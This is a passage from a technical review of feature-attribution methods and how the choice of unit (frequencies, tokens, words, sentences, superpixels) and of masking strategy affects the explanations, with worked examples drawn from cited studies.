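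Ordinary Integrated Gradients can't be used directly with the Fourier transform, whose outputs are complex numbers. Kechris and colleagues therefore write each one as $z_k = p_k + iq_k$, treat $p_k$ and $q_k$ as two separate inputs, and add their scores. With $g$ for the model preceded by the inverse transform, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_k = (p_k - \hat p_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial p_k}\,dt + (q_k - \hat q_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial q_k}\,dt$$

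The paper's main definition puts both parts into one expression:

$$\mathrm{IG}_k = 2\int_0^1 \mathrm{Re}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_k}\,(z_k - \hat z_k)\right]dt$$

The factor of 2 appears because the complex derivative is defined as half of $\partial g/\partial p_k - i\,\partial g/\partial q_k$. The scores still satisfy the sum rule.

For the Fourier transform, this gives the same scores as ordinary Integrated Gradients with a virtual inspection layer, because a straight line between two sets of frequencies is also a straight line between the two recordings. The same is true of any transform whose inverse just adds parts together, including the ones in all three applications below. The new method gives different scores for transforms such as the cepstrum, which takes the logarithm of the frequencies.

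The first application is a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. Arm movements disturb the signal, so the network might follow the movement instead of the pulse. In a recording where its estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, the heart's frequency and twice that frequency had the highest scores. In another, where it was off by 26.78, the highest scores were for frequencies unrelated to the heart.

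Kechris and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring 3% of units, or kept only the highest-scoring units, and measured how much the estimate changed. The table shows the average change in beats per minute for 15 people.

| Test | Frequencies chosen by score | Moments chosen by score | Random frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 3% (larger is better) | 66.4 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Keep only the top 3% (smaller is better) | 38.0 | 94.6 | 123.7 |
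| Keep only the top half (smaller is better) | 9.9 | 58.6 | 66.7 |

A pulse takes up only a few frequencies but lasts through the whole recording, so keeping 3% of the moments could never preserve it. That supports using frequencies for this task, but it doesn't show that the scores for moments were wrong. Random frequencies are also an easy comparison, since most frequencies in a pulse signal contain almost no energy. Removing the strongest frequencies would have been a harder comparison, and Brüsch and colleagues included it in their FreqRISE tests.

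Each electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of brain activity, muscle movement and electrical interference. Independent component analysis separates the mixture into sources, much as several microphones can be used to separate the voices in a room. Each source then becomes a unit in the explanation. In one recording, a seizure detector relied mostly on the source that contained most of the epileptic activity, and hardly at all on the sources with muscle activity.

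Across recordings, removing the top source changed the predicted probability of a seizure by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.01 for removing a random source. Keeping only the top source changed it by 0.07, compared with 0.44 for keeping only a random one. These tests compare units of the same kind, so they are better evidence for the scores than the heart-rate test is.

**Forecasting.** The third application explains a forecast using two components, a trend and a repeating seasonal pattern. Kechris and colleagues gave an artificial series to TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model. The forecast for the next step was off by 0.2, with a score of 7.5 for the trend and −1.96 for the season. Further ahead, the error grew to 2.14. The trend's score was 21% off the true trend, while the season's was 5.1% off, so most of the error came from underestimating the trend. Scores for individual time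 points had mostly highlighted the latest values, which would not have helped a developer see what to fix. This application has no insertion or deletion test to support it.

### Bands of frequencies

Single frequencies, like single moments, can be too fine a unit, because natural sounds and brain waves usually spread over a range of neighbouring frequencies. *FLEXtime* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits a recording into frequency bands, using one filter for each. It then learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each band, aiming to preserve the prediction while keeping the total weight low.

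On brain recordings from sleeping people, keeping only FLEXtime's top 10% of frequencies gave the correct sleep stage an average probability of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for Integrated Gradients, 0.64 for FreqRISE and 0.29 for random frequencies. FLEXtime was best or tied for best on all six tasks tested. But the researchers chose the number of bands for each task (such as 64 for heartbeats and 256 for sleep) using the same measure on separate data, which may have helped FLEXtime.

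The bands also matched what sleep researchers look for. In the stage called N2, which is known for short bursts of activity at 12 to 14 Hz, the scores peaked near 3 Hz and 13 Hz.

Sleep researchers already know which frequency bands matter, but analysts in other fields may want to discover them. *CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) uses virtual inspection layers to find patterns that a network responds to across a whole dataset. In vibration recordings from machine bearings, one pattern was a sharp peak at about 2,000 Hz at the drive end of the machine, which gives an engineer something specific to check. In a test on artificial data whose classes differed by frequency, the patterns found had no readable shape when shown over time instead of by frequency.

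### Clicks, hums and choosing the wrong transform

All these methods leave the choice of transform to the analyst. Brüsch and colleagues note in the FreqRISE paper that no existing method can determine the right transform. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice can produce clean-looking but misleading scores. Tran, Doan and colleagues (2025), in *MIX*, combine several time-frequency views instead of relying on one.

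The choice matters because an event that is brief in time is always spread out in frequency. A steady hum occupies one frequency and every moment. A click occupies one moment and every frequency equally, so frequency scores would divide its credit into thousands of small pieces. In general, if a recording of $N$ values is non-zero at $N_t$ moments and has $N_f$ non-zero frequencies, then

$$N_t N_f \geq N$$

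In *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025) apply this bound to scores. Suppose a recording has 1,000 values, and the scores fall on 10 moments in one explanation and 10 frequencies in the other. The product is 100, which is less than 1,000, so the two explanations can't be describing the same feature. One of their artificial recordings contained both a short shape and a strong wave. The scores over time highlighted only the shape and the scores over frequency highlighted only the wave, so either explanation alone would have missed one of the two patterns the model used.

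The bound is unreliable as an automatic check, though. With most attribution methods, it rarely flagged recordings that contained both features. With LIME, it flagged at least 78% of recordings for two of the networks, including those that contained only one feature. The bound is a theorem about recordings, so noisy attribution scores can violate it. Looking at both explanations is safer than relying on the check to detect a difference between them.

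Removing a frequency also changes the sound throughout the recording. Take a recording of 100 values that are all 0 except for a single click of height 1. Removing the wave with five cycles lowers the click to 0.98 and adds a ripple of up to 0.02 across the rest of the recording. Brüsch and colleagues took a recording of a man saying "one" and set all frequencies outside 124 to 130 Hz to zero, which created oscillations that were especially visible in the first third of the recording. When a frequency is removed, a change in the model's prediction may therefore be partly due to sounds that the removal added. Filters with gradual edges, like those in FLEXtime, avoided the oscillations in this example, but they make neighbouring bands overlap slightly, so removing one band also weakens the edges of the next.

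## Text explained by token, word or sentence

Spaces separate the words in written text, and full stops separate the sentences. But a language model receives the text as tokens, the pieces that a program called a tokenizer cuts it into. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) uses a clinical note with a dangerously low blood pressure reading of 68/40. The note includes the sentences "BP 68/40 mmHg, cold clammy skin. Family is very worried." An analyst could divide them in at least four ways. The last row shows what one tokenizer might produce.

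| Unit | The passage divided into units | Number of units |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | BP 68/40 mmHg, cold clammy skin. · Family is very worried. | 2 |
| Phrase | BP 68/40 mmHg · cold clammy skin · Family · is very worried | 4 |
| Word | BP · 68/40 · mmHg · cold · clammy · skin · Family · is · very · worried | 10 |
| Token | BP · 68 · / · 40 · mm · Hg · , · cold · cl · ammy · skin · . · Family · is · very · worried · . | 17 |

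A doctor reads the blood pressure 68/40 as one fact, but tokenizers often split it. Here it is split into three tokens, and a tokenizer that separates every digit would split it into five.

This makes token scores hard to compare between models. Suppose the reading adds 0.30 to two models' predictions, and the credit spreads evenly over its tokens. The first model splits the reading into three tokens, which get 0.10 each, and the second splits it into five, which get 0.06 each. A chart of the highest-scoring tokens would make the reading look less important to the second model, although both rely on it equally. The neighbouring words' Shapley values may differ too. Delaunay's seven models had three incompatible vocabularies, so the main analysis scored words.

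### Turning token scores into word scores

Methods that alter the input can remove a whole word at once. Methods that use a model's gradients or attention (how strongly the model draws on each earlier token) give each token a score, and an analyst can combine the scores of a word's tokens by taking their sum, mean or maximum.

All of these can disagree. For example, a model might output 1 (emergency) if the note contains "BP" and at least one of "68" and "40", and 0 otherwise. This is the earlier three-part model plus a slash that has no effect. The Shapley values are 2/3 for "BP", 1/6 for "68", 1/6 for "40" and 0 for the slash.

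| How the analyst scores "68/40" | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the token scores | 1/6 + 0 + 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Mean of the token scores | 1/3 ÷ 3 | 1/9 |
| Maximum of the token scores | the larger of 1/6 and 0 | 1/6 |
| Shapley value of the whole word | the word and "BP" share the credit | 1/2 |
| Drop in output when only this word is missing | 1 − 0 | 1 |

Summing a word's token scores preserves the total. Averaging them lowers the score of a word with many tokens, even if some are only punctuation. Taking the maximum ignores every token but one. Scoring the whole word directly is best for comparing models, because the unit is the same whichever tokenizer a model uses. It also avoids testing the model on fragments such as "BP /40", which wouldn't appear in a nurse's note.

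### Every occurrence of a word at once

By default, LIME treats each distinct word in a text as one unit. If a review contains "good" ten times, LIME deletes all ten together. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) works out the scores this produces.

If LIME deletes $s$ of the $d$ distinct words, the altered text gets the weight

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

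At the default width, $\nu = 0.25$, a text with half its distinct words deleted gets a weight of about 0.5, and an empty text gets about 0.0003. The weight depends only on how many distinct words are deleted, so deleting all ten copies of "good" lowers it as much as deleting a word that occurs once.

Mardaoui and Garreau studied models that receive text as TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the document and rare in other documents. For a linear model of this kind, LIME's score for a word is approximately the model's weight for the word times its TF-IDF value. For simple decision trees, the words that decide the outcome get large scores. LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of its explanations of each model, so its explanation of a random forest is the average of its explanations of the trees.

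These are good properties, but the proof covers only very large numbers of altered texts. The number required grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with $e^{10/\nu^2}$, a factor that exceeds $10^{69}$ at the default width. LIME uses 5,000 altered texts by default. Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments support the formulas with far fewer texts than the proof requires, so the bound is probably very loose.

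Choosing the width is a bigger practical problem. In one example, the word "came" had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

TF-IDF also ignores word order, so a model that uses it can't distinguish one occurrence of "good" from another, and it makes sense to treat them all as one feature. A language model can respond differently to each occurrence, so LIME's option to score every position separately suits it better.

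### What "not good" loses

Scoring each word separately causes a problem even when no word repeats. A sentiment model might output +1 for "good", −1 for "not good" and 0 for anything else. When the review "The film was not good" is compared with an empty text, only "not" and "good" affect the output.

| Order of arrival | Change from "good" | Change from "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | +1 | −2 |
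| "not", then "good" | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | −1 |

A reader would wrongly conclude from these Shapley values that "good" played no part and that "not" is a negative word in itself. Leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time from the full text, gives −1 for "good" and −2 for "not", a total of −3, although the output fell by only 1. Treating "not good" as one phrase gives −1, which is correct but doesn't show how the words combine.

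Treating repeated words as one feature can make an explanation misleading. In "The food was good but the service was not good", the first "good" has a Shapley value of +1 and the second has 0. If both form one unit, as in LIME's default setting, that unit gets +1, and a display that highlights both words would wrongly show the second as positive.

To measure how two units $a$ and $b$ combine, an analyst can run the model four times and calculate

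$$v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

The result is 0 if their effects simply add up. For "not good" it is −1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −2.

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured interactions of this kind in language models. In BERT, which fills in missing words, pairs of tokens inside fixed expressions such as "break a leg" interacted more than average pairs. In GPT-2, which predicts the next word, such pairs interacted more than average mainly when the two tokens were further apart and further from the word being predicted. In a multilingual relative of BERT, tokens from the same word interacted less than the average pair of neighbouring tokens in English, German and Turkish. Adding up token scores to get word scores may therefore lose less information than adding up word scores to get phrase scores. This evidence is indirect because the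 models were predicting words, not classifying texts.

Delaunay tested the problem directly, using rules with a known answer. The models were decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer in one pass instead of writing text. Delaunay told them to classify a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". Some rules required either of two words, and others required both.

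When either code word alone was enough to produce the output, removing one of them hardly changed it. Only 64% of the two words that leave-one-out ranked highest were code words, compared with 74% for LIME and 98% for KernelSHAP. When both code words were necessary, the figure was at least 96% for all three methods.

The same thing happened without planted rules. In a note about a patient with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, removing any single word lowered the predicted probability of an emergency by less than 0.01. The third-ranked word under leave-one-out was "glasses", from a remark that the patient wears them for reading. KernelSHAP ranked "slurred" first but put "ambulance" second, ahead of "droop".

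Even when a method finds both code words, it gives them similar scores under either rule, so a reader can't tell whether one word is enough. The four-run calculation gives −1 if either word is enough and +1 if both are necessary, and its sign was right in at least 98% of Delaunay's cases. But "not good" also gives a negative result, although neither word can replace the other. The sign can therefore be used to tell the rules apart only when both words push the output in the same direction.

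Delaunay then asked four other models to predict one decision model's answers in 55 cases with code words. Given only ordinary scores, the largest of the four was right 80% of the time. When also given which pairs were substitutes and which worked only together, it was right 98% of the time. A second model improved by a similar amount, and the other two barely changed.

### Deleting a word or masking it

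An explanation can remove a word by deleting it or by replacing it with a mask symbol. Both have the same effect on a TF-IDF model. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) points out that replacing a word with one outside the model's vocabulary is equivalent to deleting it, because the unknown word has a value of zero.

Deleting a word and replacing it with a mask symbol have different effects on a language model. Deletion moves all the later words forward. A mask symbol keeps the other words in position, but many models were trained without one. BERT learned by filling in masked words, whereas models that learned only to predict the next token usually had no masks in their training text.

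Delaunay compared the two on a small model of the second type. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Delaunay measured comprehensiveness, the average fall in the predicted answer's probability after removing the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. A larger fall means a better ranking.

| Ranking of the words | Fall with deletion | Fall with mask symbols |
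|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.584 |
| KernelSHAP on log-odds | 0.664 | 0.598 |
| Random order | 0.195 | 0.297 |

Delaunay attributes the lower results with masks to the model being unfamiliar with the mask symbol. The result for the random order went up, so the symbols apparently disturbed the model even when they covered unimportant words. This makes it harder to tell a good ranking from a bad one, and KernelSHAP's lead over the random order shrank from 0.46 to 0.29.

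The comparison is biased toward deletion, because Delaunay computed all the rankings by deleting words and used masks only to test them. It still supports deletion as the default for this type of model, but a model trained with masks could give the opposite result. A second language model can instead rewrite the sentence without the word, which keeps the text fluent but takes more computation and adds randomness. Sarpong and Commey recommend that every study report how it removes words.

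### Tokens against words, and words against sentences

Delaunay also tested whether scoring tokens instead of words would have changed the results. On the same small model and 100 texts, the comprehensiveness of each scoring method changed by no more than 0.02. For KernelSHAP, it was 0.658 with words and 0.662 with tokens on the sentence pairs, and 0.453 with words and 0.469 with tokens on the clinical notes.

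Words are therefore a safe choice for comparing the quality of rankings across models. The test doesn't show that a particular word such as "68/40" keeps its score, because the results are averages over whole texts and common English words are often single tokens. Removing 10% of the tokens also removes a slightly different amount of text than removing 10% of the words.

The choice between words and sentences can matter much more. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces a statement in an AI assistant's answer back through a long conversation. In one example, an airline's assistant promises that travel insurance will cover a full refund, based on a health problem the customer mentioned earlier and an insurance entry in the booking record. Tokengeist finds the messages that influenced the statement, then the messages that influenced those, until it reaches the original sources.

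At each step, the basic version adds up the attention to the tokens in each sentence and gives each message the score of its highest-scoring sentence. Tang and colleagues tried replacing sentences with words in three scoring methods, using 122 statements from 20 conversations. They measured how well the links between messages matched a reference, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Scoring method | Better unit | Size of the advantage |
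|---|---|---|
| Average attention | Sentences | 0.16 on one dataset, 0.13 on the other |
| AT2, which learns how much weight to give each part of the attention | Mostly sentences | 0.11 on one dataset, mixed results on the other |
| AttnTrace, which averages attention over random parts of the text | Words | 0.07 on one of the datasets |

Tang and colleagues attribute the result for average attention to the model's tendency to attend strongly to punctuation and common words. An example shows why sentences help. Suppose one message contains a comma with a score of 0.05 and nothing else of note, while another contains a relevant sentence of ten words that score 0.01 each. The first message ranks higher when words are the units, by 0.05 to 0.01, but the second ranks higher when scores are summed over each sentence, by 0.10 to 0.05.

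AttnTrace already averages over many random selections, and smaller units let it select text more precisely. On the same dataset, using words as units also raised the share of original sources it found by 28 percentage points. But this required so many more runs that Tang and colleagues used sentences for all their main experiments.

The test was small and used a single model. Other AI models produced the reference links, with some human checking, so a better score means closer agreement with those annotations but doesn't prove that the explained model used a given sentence. Still, the same change of unit helped one scoring method and hurt another, so the best unit may depend on the method.

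### From paragraphs down to words

Scoring every word of a long document is slow and produces more numbers than most readers want. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, a method that scores large units of text first and then divides only the most important ones.

1. Split the text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. A grammar parser finds the phrases.
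2. Score the large units, for example the sentences.
3. Replace the few highest-scoring sentences with their phrases or words, and keep the other sentences whole.
4. Score this mixed set of units.

A document with 50 sentences of 20 words each has 1,000 words. If an analyst scores the sentences and then divides the top two into words, the second round has 48 sentences and 40 words, or 88 units.

MExGen explains models that write text, so it also needs a way to turn their output into a number. If the model reveals its probabilities, MExGen uses the average log-probability of the original answer $y$, with its $\ell$ tokens, when the model receives the altered input $x$:

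$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

If the model returns only text, MExGen measures how similar its new answer is to the original one.

MExGen offers three scoring methods that keep the number of runs proportional to the number of units. The first is leave-one-out. The second, C-LIME, is a version of LIME that uses fewer altered texts and removes only a few units at a time. The third, L-SHAP, approximates a Shapley value by removing only a unit and its near neighbours. L-SHAP saves many runs this way, but it can't detect that a sentence matters only when another one, several paragraphs away, is missing.

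Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on news summaries and on questions about short passages. MExGen identified the parts that mattered most to the output more reliably than a version of LIME and PartitionSHAP, which is the SHAP software's default method for text. People who judged the explanations broadly agreed with this result. The version of LIME scored the same sentences, phrases and words as MExGen, so MExGen's advantage over it must come from how it scores them. PartitionSHAP differed from MExGen in both units and scoring. These tests therefore don't show how much starting with large units helps.

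### Evidence in a paragraph that scores low

Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CafGa*, point out a weakness of this approach. If the method divides only the highest-scoring group, it can fail to pinpoint important evidence in the others. One way this happens is that opposite effects cancel out:

| Paragraph | Scores of its sentences | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2, +0.1 | +0.3 |
| B | +0.6, −0.5 | +0.1 |

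A method that divides only the highest-scoring paragraph will choose A and miss the two most influential sentences in the document. Leave-one-out can similarly miss a decisive fact if two paragraphs state it, because removing either one alone doesn't change the prediction and both score zero.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses MExGen to score the sentences of a passage and then the words in the top-scoring sentence. This is reasonable when the answer to a question is in one sentence, but if the answer combines two sentences, the reader gets word scores for only one of them.

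Dividing one or two low-scoring paragraphs as well takes little extra work and would expose the cancellation in B. To look for repetition, an analyst can remove several low-scoring paragraphs together and see whether the output changes.

### Groups that users choose

Boyle and colleagues' tool, CafGa, lets users decide where to divide the text. They can start with words, sentences or paragraphs and then select any run of words as a separate unit. CafGa calculates KernelSHAP scores for these units and shows deletion and insertion curves, with the share of words removed or added on the horizontal axis.

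In Boyle and colleagues' example, GPT-4o mini has to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who doesn't eat raw meat. The restaurant serves only steak tartare, and the model correctly says no. With sentences as units, the two sentences containing these facts scored highest, but they also contained other information. The user then made phrases such as "signature and only dish" separate units, and these scored highly too. The fidelity score, which CafGa calculates from the curves, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

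Part of that rise is expected with smaller units. If three words in a twenty-word sentence make the difference, isolating them means the deletion test can change the answer by removing three words instead of twenty. The new explanation locates the evidence more precisely, but the sentence scores weren't wrong.

Ten people, six of them with machine-learning experience, used CafGa to explain predictions on five types of task. The experienced users rated its ease of use 5.0 out of 7 on average, and the others rated it 3.0. Both groups found it helpful for understanding the model, with averages of 5.8 and 6.3.

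Four experts then compared some of these explanations with automatic ones for the same predictions. They preferred the explanation with human-made groups 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% of the time and PartitionSHAP's 8% of the time. Their preference for human-made groups was strongest, at 75%, for questions that require combining several facts. For finding errors in prompts, they preferred human-made groups in half the comparisons and PartitionSHAP in the other half.

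The study is too small to show much about individual tasks, and it measured which explanation the experts found most helpful. People may prefer groups that match their own idea of the right reasoning, even if the model didn't reason that way. The fidelity score is a partial check on this, but Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on removing text, just as the explanation does. CafGa also estimates each probability from only ten answers, which gives a standard error of up to 0.16, so small differences between groups may be noise.

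Boyle and colleagues conclude from the restaurant example that the model followed the correct reasoning. The scores show that both facts mattered, but either one alone might have been enough for the model to answer no. The four-run calculation could test this for one pair of phrases, but finding such combinations in a long prompt requires a search method.

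## Photographs explained by pixel, region or object

A sentence is already divided into words, but a photograph reaches a model as a grid of coloured pixels. Even a small photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 of them, and nothing in the file marks where a cat ends and the sofa begins. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) lists five kinds of unit that an explanation could score.

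| Unit | Example | What its score can show | What its score can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | One dot on the cat's ear | An exact position | Much of an effect, since one dot rarely matters |
| Square patch | A square of 32 by 32 pixels | A rough position | Whether the ear or the wall behind it mattered |
| Superpixel | The pale inside of the ear | Which visible piece mattered | Whether pieces mattered together as an object |
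| Object outline | The whole cat | Whether the cat or the sofa mattered | Which part of the cat mattered |
| Attribute | "Furry", "two ears" | Which property mattered | Where in the picture it mattered |

Scoring every pixel takes a lot of computation, and the highest-scoring pixels often form scattered specks. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) therefore turns pixel scores into regions. It keeps each superpixel in which a large enough share of the pixels score above a threshold. It looks for the highest threshold at which the model still gives its original prediction from the kept superpixels alone.

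Mucsányi and colleagues point out that outlines of individual objects leave out things like road and sky, so units drawn this way don't cover the whole picture. If a model recognises cars by the road under them, and the road is never a unit, no score can show that the model relies on it. The remedy is to treat the background as one or more units too.

An attribute such as "two ears" may describe the cat perfectly without having affected the prediction. Testing whether it did requires removing the attribute from the picture, but painting over a region also removes everything else there.

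Superpixels are the usual compromise. On scanned documents, where Telnoff and colleagues found that they can fail, page layout is another source of units.

### How software draws superpixels

*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) describes the common superpixel algorithms. One of them, SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering), lets the user choose the approximate number of superpixels, $k$.

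1. Place $k$ centres on a regular grid. With $N$ pixels in the picture, the spacing is $S = \sqrt{N/k}$. Then move each centre to the flattest spot among the nine nearest pixels, so that it doesn't start on an edge.
2. Assign each pixel to the nearby centre with the smallest distance $D$, which combines the difference in colour $d_c$ with the distance in the picture $d_s$:

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

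3. Move each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and repeat the assignment until the centres barely move.
4. Attach any stray fragments to a neighbouring superpixel.

The setting $m$ controls how much position counts relative to colour. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with 49 superpixels, the centres are spaced about 32 pixels apart. Suppose a pixel lies 16 pixels from a centre whose colour differs by 12, and 24 pixels from another whose colour differs by 4. With $m = 10$, the combined distances are 13 and 8.5, so the pixel joins the centre with the more similar colour. With $m = 40$, they are 23.3 and 30.3, so it joins the closer one. Raising $m$ therefore changes the regions from ragged shapes that follow colours to compact ones that look more like squares.

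Quickshift, LIME's default segmentation method, treats each pixel as a point with a colour and a position, and measures how densely other points surround it. It then links each pixel to a nearby one in a denser area, forming chains that lead to local density peaks. Pixels whose chains end at the same peak form a superpixel. Users can influence the number of superpixels only indirectly, for example by limiting how long a link may be.

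Neither algorithm recognizes objects. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) found in *LIMEcraft* that automatic superpixels can merge different objects when one partly covers another or the picture is noisy, and that patterns such as zebra stripes disrupt the segmentation.

### Hiding a dog behind its own colours

LIME hides a superpixel by filling it with its mean colour. Sokol and Flach tested this on a photograph that a model labelled "Eskimo dog" with 84% probability. They divided the photograph into 11 superpixels and hid all but one.

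| How they hid ten of the 11 regions | Probability of "Eskimo dog" |
|---|---|
| Each region's own mean colour | 78% |
| A different random colour for each region | 56% |
| Black | 15% |

When each hidden region was filled with its mean colour, the model was almost as confident as with the full photograph. The hidden regions still formed a coarse mosaic of the dog. With such pictures, there is very little change in output to divide among the regions, so an explanation may make all of them look unimportant.

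Filling the hidden regions with random colours destroys the mosaic, but the borders between patches still trace the outlines in the picture. Filling them with black removes the borders between hidden regions, but the edge between a hidden region and a visible one remains.

Smaller regions make the problem with mean colours worse, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. On a shirt with black and white stripes, a region that covers several stripes has a grey mean colour, so hiding it removes the stripes, but a region within one stripe has a mean colour of black or white, so hiding it changes almost nothing. If every region is a single pixel, the mean colour is the pixel's own colour, so hiding the entire picture leaves it intact and every score is zero.

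An analyst therefore has to choose the size of the regions and the colour used to hide them together. If a high-scoring region is divided to find the part that mattered, the scores may fall just because the smaller pieces are harder to hide.

### From five regions to 40

Sokol and Flach then ran a wider test on square photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They resized each one to 256 by 256 pixels and used SLIC to cut it into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 regions. For each number of hidden regions, from none to all, they tried 100 random selections.

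They repeated this with 11 ways of colouring the hidden regions. Six were fixed colours (black, white, red, green, blue and pink), one was the mean colour, and four were random. The random versions used either one colour for all hidden regions or a separate colour for each, and either kept the same colours across all altered pictures or drew new ones for each picture.

The measure was the squared difference between the probability of the model's top class before and after the hiding. For the dog photograph, it would be $(0.84 - 0.78)^2 = 0.004$ with mean colours and $(0.84 - 0.15)^2 = 0.476$ with black.

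Mean colours changed the prediction less than any of the other ten options, and the gap widened as the number of regions rose from five to 40. Those ten differed little from one another at any number of regions. Separate random colours were only negligibly less effective than a single colour. Mean colours were therefore weak in general, but the gap between 56% and 15% in the dog photograph was unusually large.

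A large change in the prediction may come partly from how strange the altered picture looks. But if a model still recognises a photograph with nearly everything "removed", the removal has clearly failed.

Sokol and Flach use this result to question a famous example from Ribeiro and colleagues, in which LIME showed that a model distinguished wolves from Eskimo dogs by the snow in the background. Filling a patch of snow with its mean colour leaves an off-white patch that still looks like snow, so LIME may not measure how the prediction changes when the snow is gone. This objection mostly suggests that LIME would understate the effect of snow, so it is a better reason to distrust a low score for a plain background than a high one.

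### No colour is neutral

A single fixed colour avoids the mosaic but can't hide everything. Blue may suggest sky or water, and black can't hide a black object. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the same fault in Integrated Gradients. With a black baseline, the black pixels of a camera match the baseline and so get a score of zero, although they probably helped the model recognise the camera. Comparing explanations made with black and white baselines would expose this fault.

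Another option is to redraw the hidden region from its surroundings. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a method by Zintgraf and colleagues that draws several plausible versions of a square patch, based on the pixels around it, and averages the model's outputs. The altered pictures look more natural, but the method runs the model several times for each patch. It also doesn't solve the snow problem, because a patch surrounded by snow will probably be redrawn as snow. The score then measures whether the patch added anything to what its surroundings already implied.

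### Malaria parasites and the shape of the regions

Schallner and colleagues made an early comparison of superpixel algorithms. They trained a network to detect malaria in photographs of blood cells, and it classified 96% of the test images correctly. They selected 100 infected cells that each had a single visible sign of the parasite, and marked that sign by hand. For the 85 of these cells that the network classified correctly, they compared the marked area with LIME's highest-scoring superpixel.

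Their measure was the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap.

| Algorithm | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact Watershed | 0.98 |

The Felzenszwalb algorithm links similar neighbouring pixels and draws borders where the differences are large. Compact Watershed treats edge strength as height, floods this landscape from chosen starting points, and draws borders where the waters meet.

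Tuning improved Quickshift far more than switching from tuned Quickshift to another algorithm did. Schallner and colleagues tuned the algorithms to maximise the overlap they reported, so overlap may be lower on new images. They also warn that Compact Watershed's small, even regions suit parasites but may not suit large, irregular features.

An overlap of 0.98 with a hand-marked area is surprisingly high, so the ranking of the algorithms is more informative than the exact figures. As with the ECGs in the ShapeX test, the overlap measures agreement with what people marked, which may not be what the network used.

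### Three hundred ways to explain the same photographs

In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) compared explanations with the model's behaviour instead. They combined different regions, ways of sampling altered pictures and scoring methods into more than 300 procedures, and applied them to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, which took close to a billion model runs.

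They divided each photograph into a seven-by-seven grid of squares or about 49 SLIC superpixels. They filled hidden regions with the average colour of the training photographs, which avoids the mosaic, and smoothed the fill so that it was strongest at a region's centre and faded towards its border.

Smoothing allows each pixel to have its own score, which is the average of the scores of the regions around it, weighted by how strongly each one hid the pixel. If two regions score 0.4 and 0.2, a pixel on their border that both hid equally gets 0.3. These pixel scores are interpolations, because the method never hides a single pixel on its own.

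Pihlgren and Främling judged the scores by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, so a larger difference is better. The table gives this difference in percentage points for four scoring methods. RISE scores a region by the model's average output when the region is visible, and PDA scores it by how far the average output falls when the region is hidden.

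| Regions and scores | PDA | LIME | KernelSHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one score per region | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid, smoothed pixel scores | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, one score per region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, smoothed pixel scores | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Switching from one score per square to smoothed scores on superpixels added about three points for every method. Switching methods within the same row changed the result by at most 1.3 points. Many papers that report a better scoring method compare complete pipelines, each with its own regions and sampling, so their gains may come from the regions.

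But the number of altered pictures mattered even more than the regions. With random sampling, KernelSHAP's average result rose from 6.8 points with 50 altered pictures to 22.3 with 400 and 24.0 with several thousand. With only 50 pictures, the choice of method also mattered, as LIME and KernelSHAP both got 6.8 and RISE got 16.0. LIME and KernelSHAP probably did worse because they fit a linear formula, which for 49 regions has 50 unknowns, including the constant. Fitting it to only 50 outputs leaves no extra data to average out the noise.

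Pihlgren and Främling caution that nobody knows whether a better result on this measure makes an explanation more useful to people.

### Letting a segmentation model find the objects

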